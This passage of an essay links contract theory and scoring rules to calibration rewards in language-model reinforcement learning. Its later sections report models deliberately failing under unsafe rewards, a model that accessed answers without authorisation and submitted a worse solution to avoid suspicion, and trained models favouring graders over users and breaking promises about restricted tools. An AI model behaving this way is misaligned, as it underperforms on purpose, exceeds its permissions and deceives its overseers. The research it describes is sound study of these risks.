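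The even-odds bet avoids this problem. Either prediction earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so everyone prefers the likelier one. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from some freedom over reports of complete certainty, the only rules that give agents no reason to lie, whatever their degree of risk aversion, are bets of this form and rules whose reward doesn't depend on the report. A principal who wants an exact probability must therefore know the agent's attitude to risk or pay in lottery tickets. With tickets, the score sets the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, and even a cautious agent wants to maximize that chance.

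If the principal does know the agent's risk aversion, the best rule for a yes-or-no event again has a single kink at the prior. Greater risk aversion can raise or lower the agent's incentive to do research. Suppose research moves the estimate from 50 per cent to 25 or 75, and a correct bet pays $1. The research is worth 25 cents to a risk-neutral agent and 26.3 cents to one who values an even chance of $1 at 41.5 cents. The risk-averse agent values it more because it makes the payment safer as well as larger on average. As risk aversion increases without limit, the value of research falls to zero, because the agent then considers only the worst case, and the bet can lose even after research.

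### Studying the market and selling to it

A salesperson has to make both kinds of effort, but the earlier menu of linear contracts doesn't reward them for studying the market. In the earlier example, one territory in three was strong, and the salesperson knew which kind they had. Suppose they must now study the market to find out. Without studying, they can take the low-share contract, which leaves them $6,000 in a strong territory and $5,000 in a weak one. Studying can't improve on this, because the high-share contract also leaves them $6,000 in a strong territory.

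With commissions of $100 and $50, reducing the fixed charge on the high-share contract can make the study worth at most $222 to a salesperson. This limit is proportional to the gap between the commissions, because the menu's payoff is also V-shaped and the gap determines how sharply it bends. To make a $400 study worthwhile, the firm needs a gap of $90. It could lower the smaller commission to $10, but then salespeople in weak territories would win only 2 extra orders instead of 10. Raising the larger commission to $140 instead would lead salespeople in strong territories to pursue orders that take more effort than they are worth.

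Chen, Lai and Xiao (2016), in *Provision of Incentives for Information Acquisition*, call this conflict between the two incentives "conflicted moral hazard". They show that a contract with a forecast, a commission and a penalty for missing the forecast can separate the two incentives. Suppose Gonik's plan has rates of $70, $100 and $130. A salesperson who hasn't studied the market does best to forecast 80 orders, but gets 100 in one territory out of three. The salesperson then loses $30 on each of the 20 surplus orders, an average of $200 over all territories, which a study would avoid. Changing the outer rates to $40 and $160 raises the study's average value to $400. The middle rate is still $100, so the salesperson sells just as hard.

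When information is costly, the forecast-based contract can therefore beat the menu, reversing the ranking in Chen's earlier comparison. But this depends on the salesperson staying after seeing the results of the study. Before any fixed charge, Gonik's plan leaves the salesperson $9,000 in a strong territory and $7,000 in a weak one, or $7,667 on average. If we ignore the cost of the study, the firm could charge $2,667 in advance and still leave an average of $5,000, which is what another job would pay. But a salesperson who then learns that the territory is weak is left with $4,333 and will want to quit or renegotiate. To prevent this, the firm can charge at most $2,000, which leaves the salesperson $5,000 in a weak territory and $7,000 in a strong one.

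A menu is better at reducing that rent. Chen and colleagues find that when salespeople can leave or renegotiate after doing the research, the better contract depends on the cost of having too much or too little stock. The forecast-based contract is more efficient when that cost is high, because the firm then needs the research badly, and the menu is more efficient when the cost is low.

### People who forecast better than others

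Salespeople also differ in how well they can forecast, however hard they try. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* assumed that everyone's forecast was equally uncertain. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* lets people differ in both forecasting skill and selling ability. One of its examples is a company that supplies fabric to the workwear maker Carhartt. The supplier makes fabric before orders arrive and has to rush production of more if they are larger than expected. Such a firm needs to know how uncertain a forecast is as well as its average.

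The model ranks forecasters by *refinement*. A skilled salesperson might predict sales of 80 to 100 in one market and 100 to 120 in another. A less skilled one can predict only 80 to 120, a blend of the two sharper forecasts. If selling harder doesn't change how refined each type's forecasts are, the firm can get both types to reveal their type and work as hard as it wants. It can do so without leaving either better off than in another job, provided it knows what forecasts each type could make. A contract that pays well only when sales land in a narrow range suits someone who can predict that range but is a poor gamble for anyone else.

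Pay under these contracts may fall as sales rise. When it does, a salesperson who can watch the orders come in has a reason to stop selling at the top of the forecast range. The model rules this out by assuming that salespeople cannot see their sales until they have finished working. If salespeople differ only in forecasting skill, the firm can use contracts under which pay always rises with sales, but this may not be possible if they also differ in selling ability.

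## Do language models trained this way become both accurate and calibrated?

A language model usually learns only from the scores it receives, without seeing the formula behind them, whereas a salesperson can read a pay plan and work out how to respond to it. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several responses to the same question, each with some reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. A program checks each answer against the known solution and computes a reward from the result and the stated confidence. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

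Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score, and a model answers one question four times.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 | +0.77 |
| Right | 50% | 0.75 | +0.53 |
| Wrong | 20% | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 | −1.03 |

Training makes both wrong answers less likely, but it has a far larger effect on the confident one. The model has to learn its chance of being right from the rewards on thousands of questions, because nobody tells it what that chance was.

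### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues call training with this reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the text often didn't support a confident answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

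| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training produced a model that was wrong 37 per cent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which implies that its stated confidence was close to 100 per cent on almost every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

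A low ECE doesn't prove much self-knowledge, though. Stating 62 per cent confidence every time would also have kept the ECE near zero, and the resulting Brier score of 0.235 would have been only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random confidence scores. The model had learned how often it was right overall, but only a limited amount about which answers to trust.

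On unfamiliar questions, correctness-only training left the model worse calibrated than before, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to an ECE of 0.21. That is still large. A model that is right 56 per cent of the time could have that error if its stated confidence averaged 77 per cent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question from unfamiliar datasets, the confidences often added up to more than 100 per cent, although only one answer could be right.

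The results in mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR reached 72.7 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, compared with 72.9 per cent and 0.26 for correctness-only training. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR reached 50.9 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.25, compared with 52.5 per cent and 0.49. In one variant, the model was first trained on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.08 in mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar subjects. But its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8 per cent, below the 47.8 per cent the model scored before any of this training.

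RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, so the improvement might have come from that analysis. A further test on HotpotQA suggests that most of it came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its responses by more than half.

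### Does the result hold up elsewhere?

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran RLCR on three models, including a Llama model. They trained on the same collection of mathematics problems but added harder competition problems to the tests. They also tried their own reward, RL-ARC, in which the model outputs one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer.

| Model | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: correctness-only | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
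|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RLCR improved calibration every time, but it lowered accuracy by two points on Qwen2.5-7B and by more than seven on the Llama model. Lee and Lee were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well, but a seven-point loss is hard to explain by tuning alone. The proof that RLCR rewards best effort describes which responses would earn the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them.

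RL-ARC starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a second penalty. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the gap between the model's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the confidence in the reasoning. This is meant to discourage the model from giving high confidence to an answer when it gives low confidence to the reasoning behind it.

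The combined reward is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent can gain by understating its confidence. If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, an agent with an even chance of being right does best by stating 40 per cent confidence in its answer and 20 per cent in its reasoning. Its average reward is then 0.20, compared with at most 0.19 if it states an honest 50 per cent. The average reward still rises with the chance of success, so the agent has no incentive to fail deliberately.

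Calibration also improved in a version of RL-ARC that should not create this bias. When Lee and Lee used only the penalty on wrong answers, the ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.15, compared with 0.16 for the full method and 0.20 for RLCR. Under that version, an agent can escape the penalty by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, so honesty about the answer is again the best policy. So the improvement probably comes from something in how the model learns, rather than from the bias offsetting the models' overconfidence or from any other incentive the reward would give a perfectly calculating agent.

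### Could someone else judge the answers?

A separate model can estimate confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, the same size as the one trained only for correctness, to predict when that first model's answers were right. In mathematics this classifier had the same ECE as RLCR, 0.10, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Two methods that needed less computation were less well calibrated. A simple formula applied to the first model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.13. The probability the first model gave to the words of its answer had an ECE of 0.26, no better than its stated confidence, because its reasoning has usually determined the answer before it writes it.

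With a separate judge, the model that answers is still rewarded only for being right, so it can't increase its reward by giving predictably wrong answers, however badly the judge's reward is designed. These comparisons don't measure that advantage. The drawback is having to train and run two large models.

Some training methods produce a judge as a by-product. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. If the reward is for correctness alone, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance of being right. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, after training Qwen3-4B on easier ones. The critic's calibration error was 0.06. A version of the model trained to state its own confidence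 had an error of 0.18, and one trained only for correctness had an error of 0.56. (Wu and colleagues used a smoothed form of ECE, which does not depend on how the answers are grouped.)

The judges did worse once the subject changed. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the critic's error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the model's own stated confidence. After training in mathematics, Damani and colleagues' best classifier had an ECE of 0.27 on unfamiliar subjects and another version had 0.33, compared with 0.25 for RLCR. The case for rewarding the model's self-assessment is therefore strongest when the model will be used on questions unlike those in its training, though the advantage over a good classifier was small.

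*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) falls between the two approaches. The same model gives the answer and the confidence, but the reward, a logarithmic score with a capped penalty, applies only to the confidence, after the answer is fixed. Damani and colleagues object that rewarding calibration alone can encourage deliberate failure. That danger is real when the reward also shapes the answer, but it is much smaller here because a model that is choosing only a number can't make an earlier answer wrong. However, the reward also does nothing to improve the answers.

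### What happens when failure pays?

Tan and colleagues trained models with rewards that are unsafe in theory, to see whether the models would deliberately fail in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of mathematics problems. The hard questions in the modified HotpotQA are those missing the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard |
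|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% |
| *Unsafe* | | | | | |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for success, log score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% |
| 1 for success, Brier weight 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% |
| *Safe* | | | | | |
| 1 for success, Brier weight 1 | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 53.2% | 41.7% | 62.5% | 20.7% | 31.7% |
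| All thresholds equally likely | 33.1% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% |

When trained with the Brier score alone or the log score alone, the model learned to get everything wrong. By the end of such a run, a typical response was "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With the Brier weight doubled, giving up should in theory earn more reward than trying only on questions that the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly. On the modified HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, roughly as expected. On DeepMath it gave up altogether, even on problems that it learned to solve half the time when trained for correctness alone. Presumably it started with less than a 50 per cent chance of solving most of them, stopped trying early, and so never improved.

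The theory was wrong about the hard BigMath problems. The model solves only 32 per cent of them, yet the double weight barely affected its accuracy. One possible explanation is that the model nearly always solves some of these problems and never solves the rest. Giving up on the rest would not lower its accuracy.

Other models also didn't consistently behave as the theory predicts. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the modified HotpotQA with the double Brier weight, it declined to answer 53 per cent of the hard questions, compared with 6 per cent after correctness-only training. The same model trained on DeepMath with the same reward showed no sign of this problem. A small Gemma model declined two thirds of the hard HotpotQA questions under the double Brier weight, but hardly any more than usual under the log score with a reward for success, which in theory is the more dangerous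 of the two. An unsafe reward therefore doesn't always cause a model to stop answering hard questions, but a developer who avoids the problem with one model and dataset can't assume that the next will avoid it too.

### A safe reward that lost accuracy anyway

The last row of the table shows the reward that weights all thresholds equally, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. A model never gains by failing under this reward, so it is puzzling that accuracy on DeepMath fell by 20 points on easy problems and 13 on hard ones. The reward did little harm on BigMath or HotpotQA.

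The hybrid reward's weak incentive at low confidence may be part of the reason. If a model raised its chance of solving some type of problem from 10 to 20 per cent, its average reward would rise by 0.10 under correctness-only training, 0.03 under the standard RLCR reward, and only 0.016 under the hybrid. Such a small difference could easily be lost in the random variation between responses, and a model that starts out weak would then take a long time to improve.

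This is a conjecture, and some of the figures don't fit it well. If small gains on difficult problems were the only cause, performance should also have fallen on the hard questions in HotpotQA and BigMath. The drop on DeepMath should have been largest on the hard problems, but it was proportionally larger on the easy ones.

Tan and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. A model that starts out overconfident is penalised heavily for confident mistakes under this reward, so training favours its less confident responses. Those are also less likely to be right, which leaves fewer correct answers to learn from. They found that accuracy generally rose more slowly under rewards that punish overconfidence heavily. The two explanations are compatible, and under either, some of the lost accuracy should come back in a longer run, but the DeepMath runs stopped after 500 steps.

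Overconfidence-4 looks like the better choice for a developer choosing a reward today. Calibration generally improved as the rewards became stricter about overconfidence, but Overconfidence-4 achieved most of that improvement, and its accuracy on DeepMath almost exactly matched that of correctness-only training. A log score with a weight of 0.19 also preserved accuracy. Both results fit the earlier argument for penalizing poor forecasts lightly when tasks are hard.

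A safe reward can also leave old behaviour largely unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27 per cent of the hard HotpotQA questions. Training with RLCR's reward left that figure at 25 per cent, while correctness-only training cut it to 6 per cent and got slightly more of the questions right. This does not happen with every model, since the Gemma model's figure fell from 42 per cent to 3 per cent under the same reward.

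Some runs failed for more mundane reasons. In a few, the model's stated confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 even when its written analysis said the answer came directly from the source, apparently because it was using a 0 to 10 scale. Tan and colleagues repeated these runs and reported the new results, which were mostly free of the fault. Two Llama models collapsed partway through training under both safe and unsafe rewards.

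### Asking for more than one number

A user might prefer to tell the model how much risk is acceptable and let it decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this first. They put a confidence threshold in each question, explained the penalty for a wrong answer, and varied the threshold at random during training. But the model refused at about the same rate at every threshold, and often refused even when the threshold was zero and a wrong guess carried no penalty.

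The researchers had more success when they asked the model for a confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. Averaging suitably scaled marks over all thresholds, as described earlier, gave them exactly RLCR's reward. Training with this reward produced an accuracy of 39.5 per cent on BeyondAIME, against 36.1 per cent for correctness-only training, although a gap of that size means little on 100 problems. The small model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than that of GPT-5, a much stronger model. Its AUROC was 0.90, while GPT-5, with an accuracy of 68 per cent, had an AUROC of 0.71 when the researchers simply asked it for its confidence.

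The improvement in calibration carried over only partly outside mathematics. On SimpleQA, training cut the model's calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10. The model was right about 6 per cent of the time, so an error of 0.46 means it claimed roughly 50 per cent confidence. That is a big improvement on near-certainty, but still too overconfident to rely on.

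Wu and colleagues also had the model give a confidence for each step of a solution. They could check only the final answer, so they had to combine these confidences into one number to reward. Multiplying them lets the model give a wrong solution a suitably low overall confidence without marking any single step as doubtful. Ten steps at 80 per cent each, for example, multiply to 11 per cent. Taking the lowest confidence instead means the model has to mark at least one step as weak to get a low overall figure. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, the AUROC was 0.79 under the minimum rule, 0.74 under multiplication and 0.62 before training. The critic did not help to locate mistakes, because its estimate fell when the model ran into a contradiction and not at the earlier step where the mistake was.

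A doctor with incomplete information often wants a list of possible diagnoses, but a model trained to give its single best guess tends to repeat that guess when asked again. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

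On a set of medical cases, each with several acceptable diagnoses, the lists contained 0.77 right answers on average, compared with 0.65 when the ordinary RLCR model answered three times, and used less than half as many words. But the first diagnosis on the list was right in only 43 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model. The reward counts right answers wherever they appear on the list, so it does not specifically reward putting the best one first.

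Calibration depended on the task. For the top diagnosis, both methods were excellently calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 for lists and 0.02 for single answers. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, lists did much worse, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13 for single answers. The model tended to give three confidences that added up to 100 per cent, which implies that the right answer must be in the list, but it was there less than 30 per cent of the time. The Brier penalty should have discouraged this. Puri and colleagues think the tendency was so strong from the start that the model rarely produced better-calibrated responses for training to reward.

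### How large were the models, and who uses these rewards?

The trained models in these comparisons had between about 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It isn't obvious how the results would change with size. A stronger model might judge its own answers better, but it might also learn more quickly that failure can be rewarded. Damani and colleagues expect the risk of deliberate wrong answers to be greater in larger models. Almost all of the tasks were short questions with an answer that a program could check.

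Most of Wu and colleagues work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, but they experimented on a small open model from another developer, so their work gives little evidence of how ByteDance trains its own products. They also noticed that accuracy rose with stated confidence in two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly at all in the other large models they tested. OpenAI may have used a reward for calibration, but other differences in training could also explain the result.

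TypeSafe, a smaller company, advertises something similar. Its model Jev answers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with probabilities. TypeSafe calls its training objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the method, according to *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an independent comparison in which swapping the "yes" and "no" labels on the two descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. Probabilities that depend so heavily on labels are a poor guide to what the model knows, regardless of the reward used in training.

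## Why might a trained model not follow the incentive?

Contract theorists assume an agent who knows how the reward works, compares the options and picks the one that earns the most reward. A salesperson fits this description fairly well, but a language model in training differs on almost every point, and some of the differences make the trainer's job easier.

### An employee and a model in training

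The firm offering a menu had to leave some salespeople an information rent because employees can turn a contract down. A model can't refuse, and its reward is only a number, so the trainer loses nothing by leaving it a rent. Rewards also have no lower limit comparable to a minimum wage. Training compares each response's reward with the average, so subtracting 10 from every reward changes nothing.

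Larger rewards also have less effect in training than they do on people. A salesperson would work much harder for ten times the commission, but multiplying every reward in training by ten only makes each adjustment to the model bigger, and some algorithms cancel even that. The relative sizes of the reward's parts matter instead, so a reward of 2 for success with the full Brier penalty is equivalent to a reward of 1 with half the penalty.

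Employees often dislike risk, like the analyst who would rather report 50 per cent than risk a bad score. Models show no evident aversion to uncertain rewards. Standard reinforcement learning optimizes for the average reward over many samples, so a gamble and a guaranteed reward with the same average have the same effect.

Effort has only a partial counterpart in models. Thinking for longer doesn't tire a model, but trainers may penalise or cap long responses. For example, extra reasoning might raise the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent and incur a length penalty of 0.1. Under correctness-only training, the extra reasoning adds 0.20 to the expected reward, which is more than the penalty. Under a reward of 1 for success minus the Brier score, it adds only 0.08, which is less than the penalty. The earlier result about effort on hard tasks therefore applies to models only if the trainer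 penalises length. Some algorithms accidentally favour long responses instead.

The biggest difference is that a model usually doesn't see the contract. An employee who hears about a new bonus can try something new to earn it, but a model has to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance before training can strengthen it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as a form of selection in which a loop runs many copies of a model, keeps those whose actions earned a reward, and drops the rest.

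Selection also strengthens whatever happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with a trait that the reward function ignores. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones.

Correctness-only training makes models overconfident, although its reward is the same whatever confidence they state. If a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, rewarding right answers also makes confidence more common, which could explain the overconfidence. In an experiment by Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026), correctness-only training raised a model's average confidence on a set of competition problems from about 88 per cent to over 98 per cent, although the model got fewer than half of them right.

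### How an algorithm can undo a proper scoring rule

Even when a reward is proper, the training algorithm can keep a model from learning to be honest. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a striking failure in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used algorithms. They studied forecasts of chancy events, such as the results of biological experiments, and GRPO processed the rewards in three steps:

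1. The model writes several forecasts of the same event, and the trainer scores them all against the one recorded outcome.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

The third step causes the trouble. For example, an event might have a 70 per cent chance of happening, and a group might contain only two forecasts, 70 per cent and 90 per cent. The reward is minus the Brier score.

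| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Lead of 90% before dividing | Lead of 90% after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +2 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.32 | −2 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.8 |

Before the division by the spread, the honest forecast does better on average, because the 90 per cent forecast loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so only the frequency of winning matters, and the 90 per cent forecast wins 70 per cent of the time. For the same reason, a 95 per cent forecast would beat the 90 per cent one, and so on up to the highest forecast available.

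In larger groups, the bias is small when forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range, but it reinforces itself once they cluster above 50 per cent. Rewards then vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence and pushes the forecasts higher still.

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a toy model that chose among 99 forecasts, from 1 to 99 per cent, for 20 categories of question. GRPO pushed it to 99 per cent whenever the true chance was above one half and to 1 per cent whenever it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect the activity of a set of other genes. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when they left out its division by the spread of the rewards. With PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the spread,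 it was 0.038 and 0.040.

A developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. If a forecast above 50 per cent counts as a "yes", the model was right 67 per cent of the time with the division and 68 per cent without it. But the reward that training was supposed to maximize, measured on a separate set of experiments, began to fall early in the GRPO run.

These runs used the logarithmic score, but Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score produces a similar bias. The closest match in self-assessment is a question the model answers the same way every time, since the answers in the group are then all right or all wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, that difference also affects the spread, and the distortion may be smaller or take another form.

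### Learning to answer and learning to state confidence

Ma and colleagues identify a different obstacle: when a single reward shapes both the answer and the confidence, improving accuracy can make confidence less accurate, and vice versa. For example, a model might have two ways of tackling a type of problem and use each half the time. The bold way is right 60 per cent of the time and comes with 95 per cent confidence. The cautious way is right 30 per cent of the time and comes with 50 per cent confidence. Switching entirely to the bold way would raise accuracy from 45 to 60 per cent but widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from 27.5 to 35 points. Switching entirely to the cautious way would narrow the gap to 20 points but lower accuracy to 30 per cent.

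Ma and colleagues prove that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. The proof covers only the next step of training, and it treats the accuracy in the calibration error as fixed, so it leaves out how getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The best response is still the bold method with an honest report of 60 per cent confidence, as the theorem behind RLCR (1 for success, minus the Brier score) implies. But RLCR rewards the bold method only 0.19 more than the cautious one, compared with 0.30 more under correctness-only training, so the model has a weaker signal to learn from.

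Their solution is to reward the two parts of a response separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the words before the marker, and the reward for calibration adjusts only the number after it. In the example, training can then lower the stated confidence from 95 to 60 per cent without making the model use the bold method less often. As with a separate judge, the model gains nothing by failing deliberately.

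They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Their method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separation, since they compare versions of the same method. Compared with RLCR, the gain was mostly in accuracy. Asking the model to state its confidence may explain part of the difference from correctness-only training, because the correctness-only model averaged 60.4 per cent when it didn't have to state one.

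On the two hardest sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8 and 24.1 per cent, compared with 40.0 and 28.3 per cent for correctness-only training. On the other three sets, RLCR was 2 to 3 points more accurate. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, but the pattern fits the earlier argument that RLCR rewards improvement only slightly on tasks where the agent is weak.

RLCR's stated confidences also clustered at the extremes. The bias that Bereket and Leskovec found may have contributed, because GRPO as Ma and colleagues define it divides by the standard deviation.

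The method with the best calibration uses a confidence reward that isn't proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. The penalty is the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, which combines whether that answer is right with the share of right answers in a group of eight. If the two count equally and six of the eight are right, the target is 87.5 per cent for a right answer and 37.5 per cent for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would minimise its expected penalty by stating 87.5 per cent, although its true chance of being right is 75 per cent. Including the group's share makes the target less noisy, and accuracy fell by two points when Ma and colleagues left it out. The steadier target may have helped the model more than an incentive to report honestly would have.

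### When the grader makes mistakes

Tan and colleagues prove their theorem for a checker that is always right. Real graders accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. A proper scoring rule then rewards an honest forecast of the grader's verdict, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right.

If a grader accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in five, a model with a 50 per cent chance of being right has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, so it does best to state 60 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of being right, it should state 28 per cent. The overstatement grows as the chance of being right falls, so it is largest on the answers where a user most needs a warning. If the grader errs at the same known rate on every answer, the developer can correct for this by subtracting 20 points from the stated confidence and dividing by 0.8.

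That correction fails once the model learns which wrong answers pass. A model whose wrong answers pass 90 per cent of the time would maximize its reward by stating at least 90 per cent confidence in them. The reward for calibration doesn't prevent this, because the stated confidence accurately forecasts whether an answer will pass rather than whether it is correct. Ofgem had a similar problem when companies could influence the estimate it used to judge their forecasts.

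Even correct labels don't help if the model can access them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then handed in a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It underperformed deliberately, but to avoid suspicion rather than to make a low forecast come true.

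### Do models come to pursue reward itself?

That model was reasoning about how someone would judge its work. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Many rewarded habits don't meet this definition. For example, a model may have learned to skip difficult software tests because that once earned reward, without having any representation of a grader.

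A model that does what its developers want is hard to tell apart in training from one that does what the grader rewards, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred code in style A and users preferred style B, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used style A in 70 per cent of its programs and the second used it in 30 per cent, the 40-point difference would show how much the model favoured the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

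They applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies tended to side more with the grader. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a second test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

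| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

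The o3 result comes from one training run and may not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blog post by vigji, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on unpublished details of o3's training.

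Variety in training is a plausible cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The paper's framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A strategy that works on only one kind of task in a hundred is reinforced only on that kind, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

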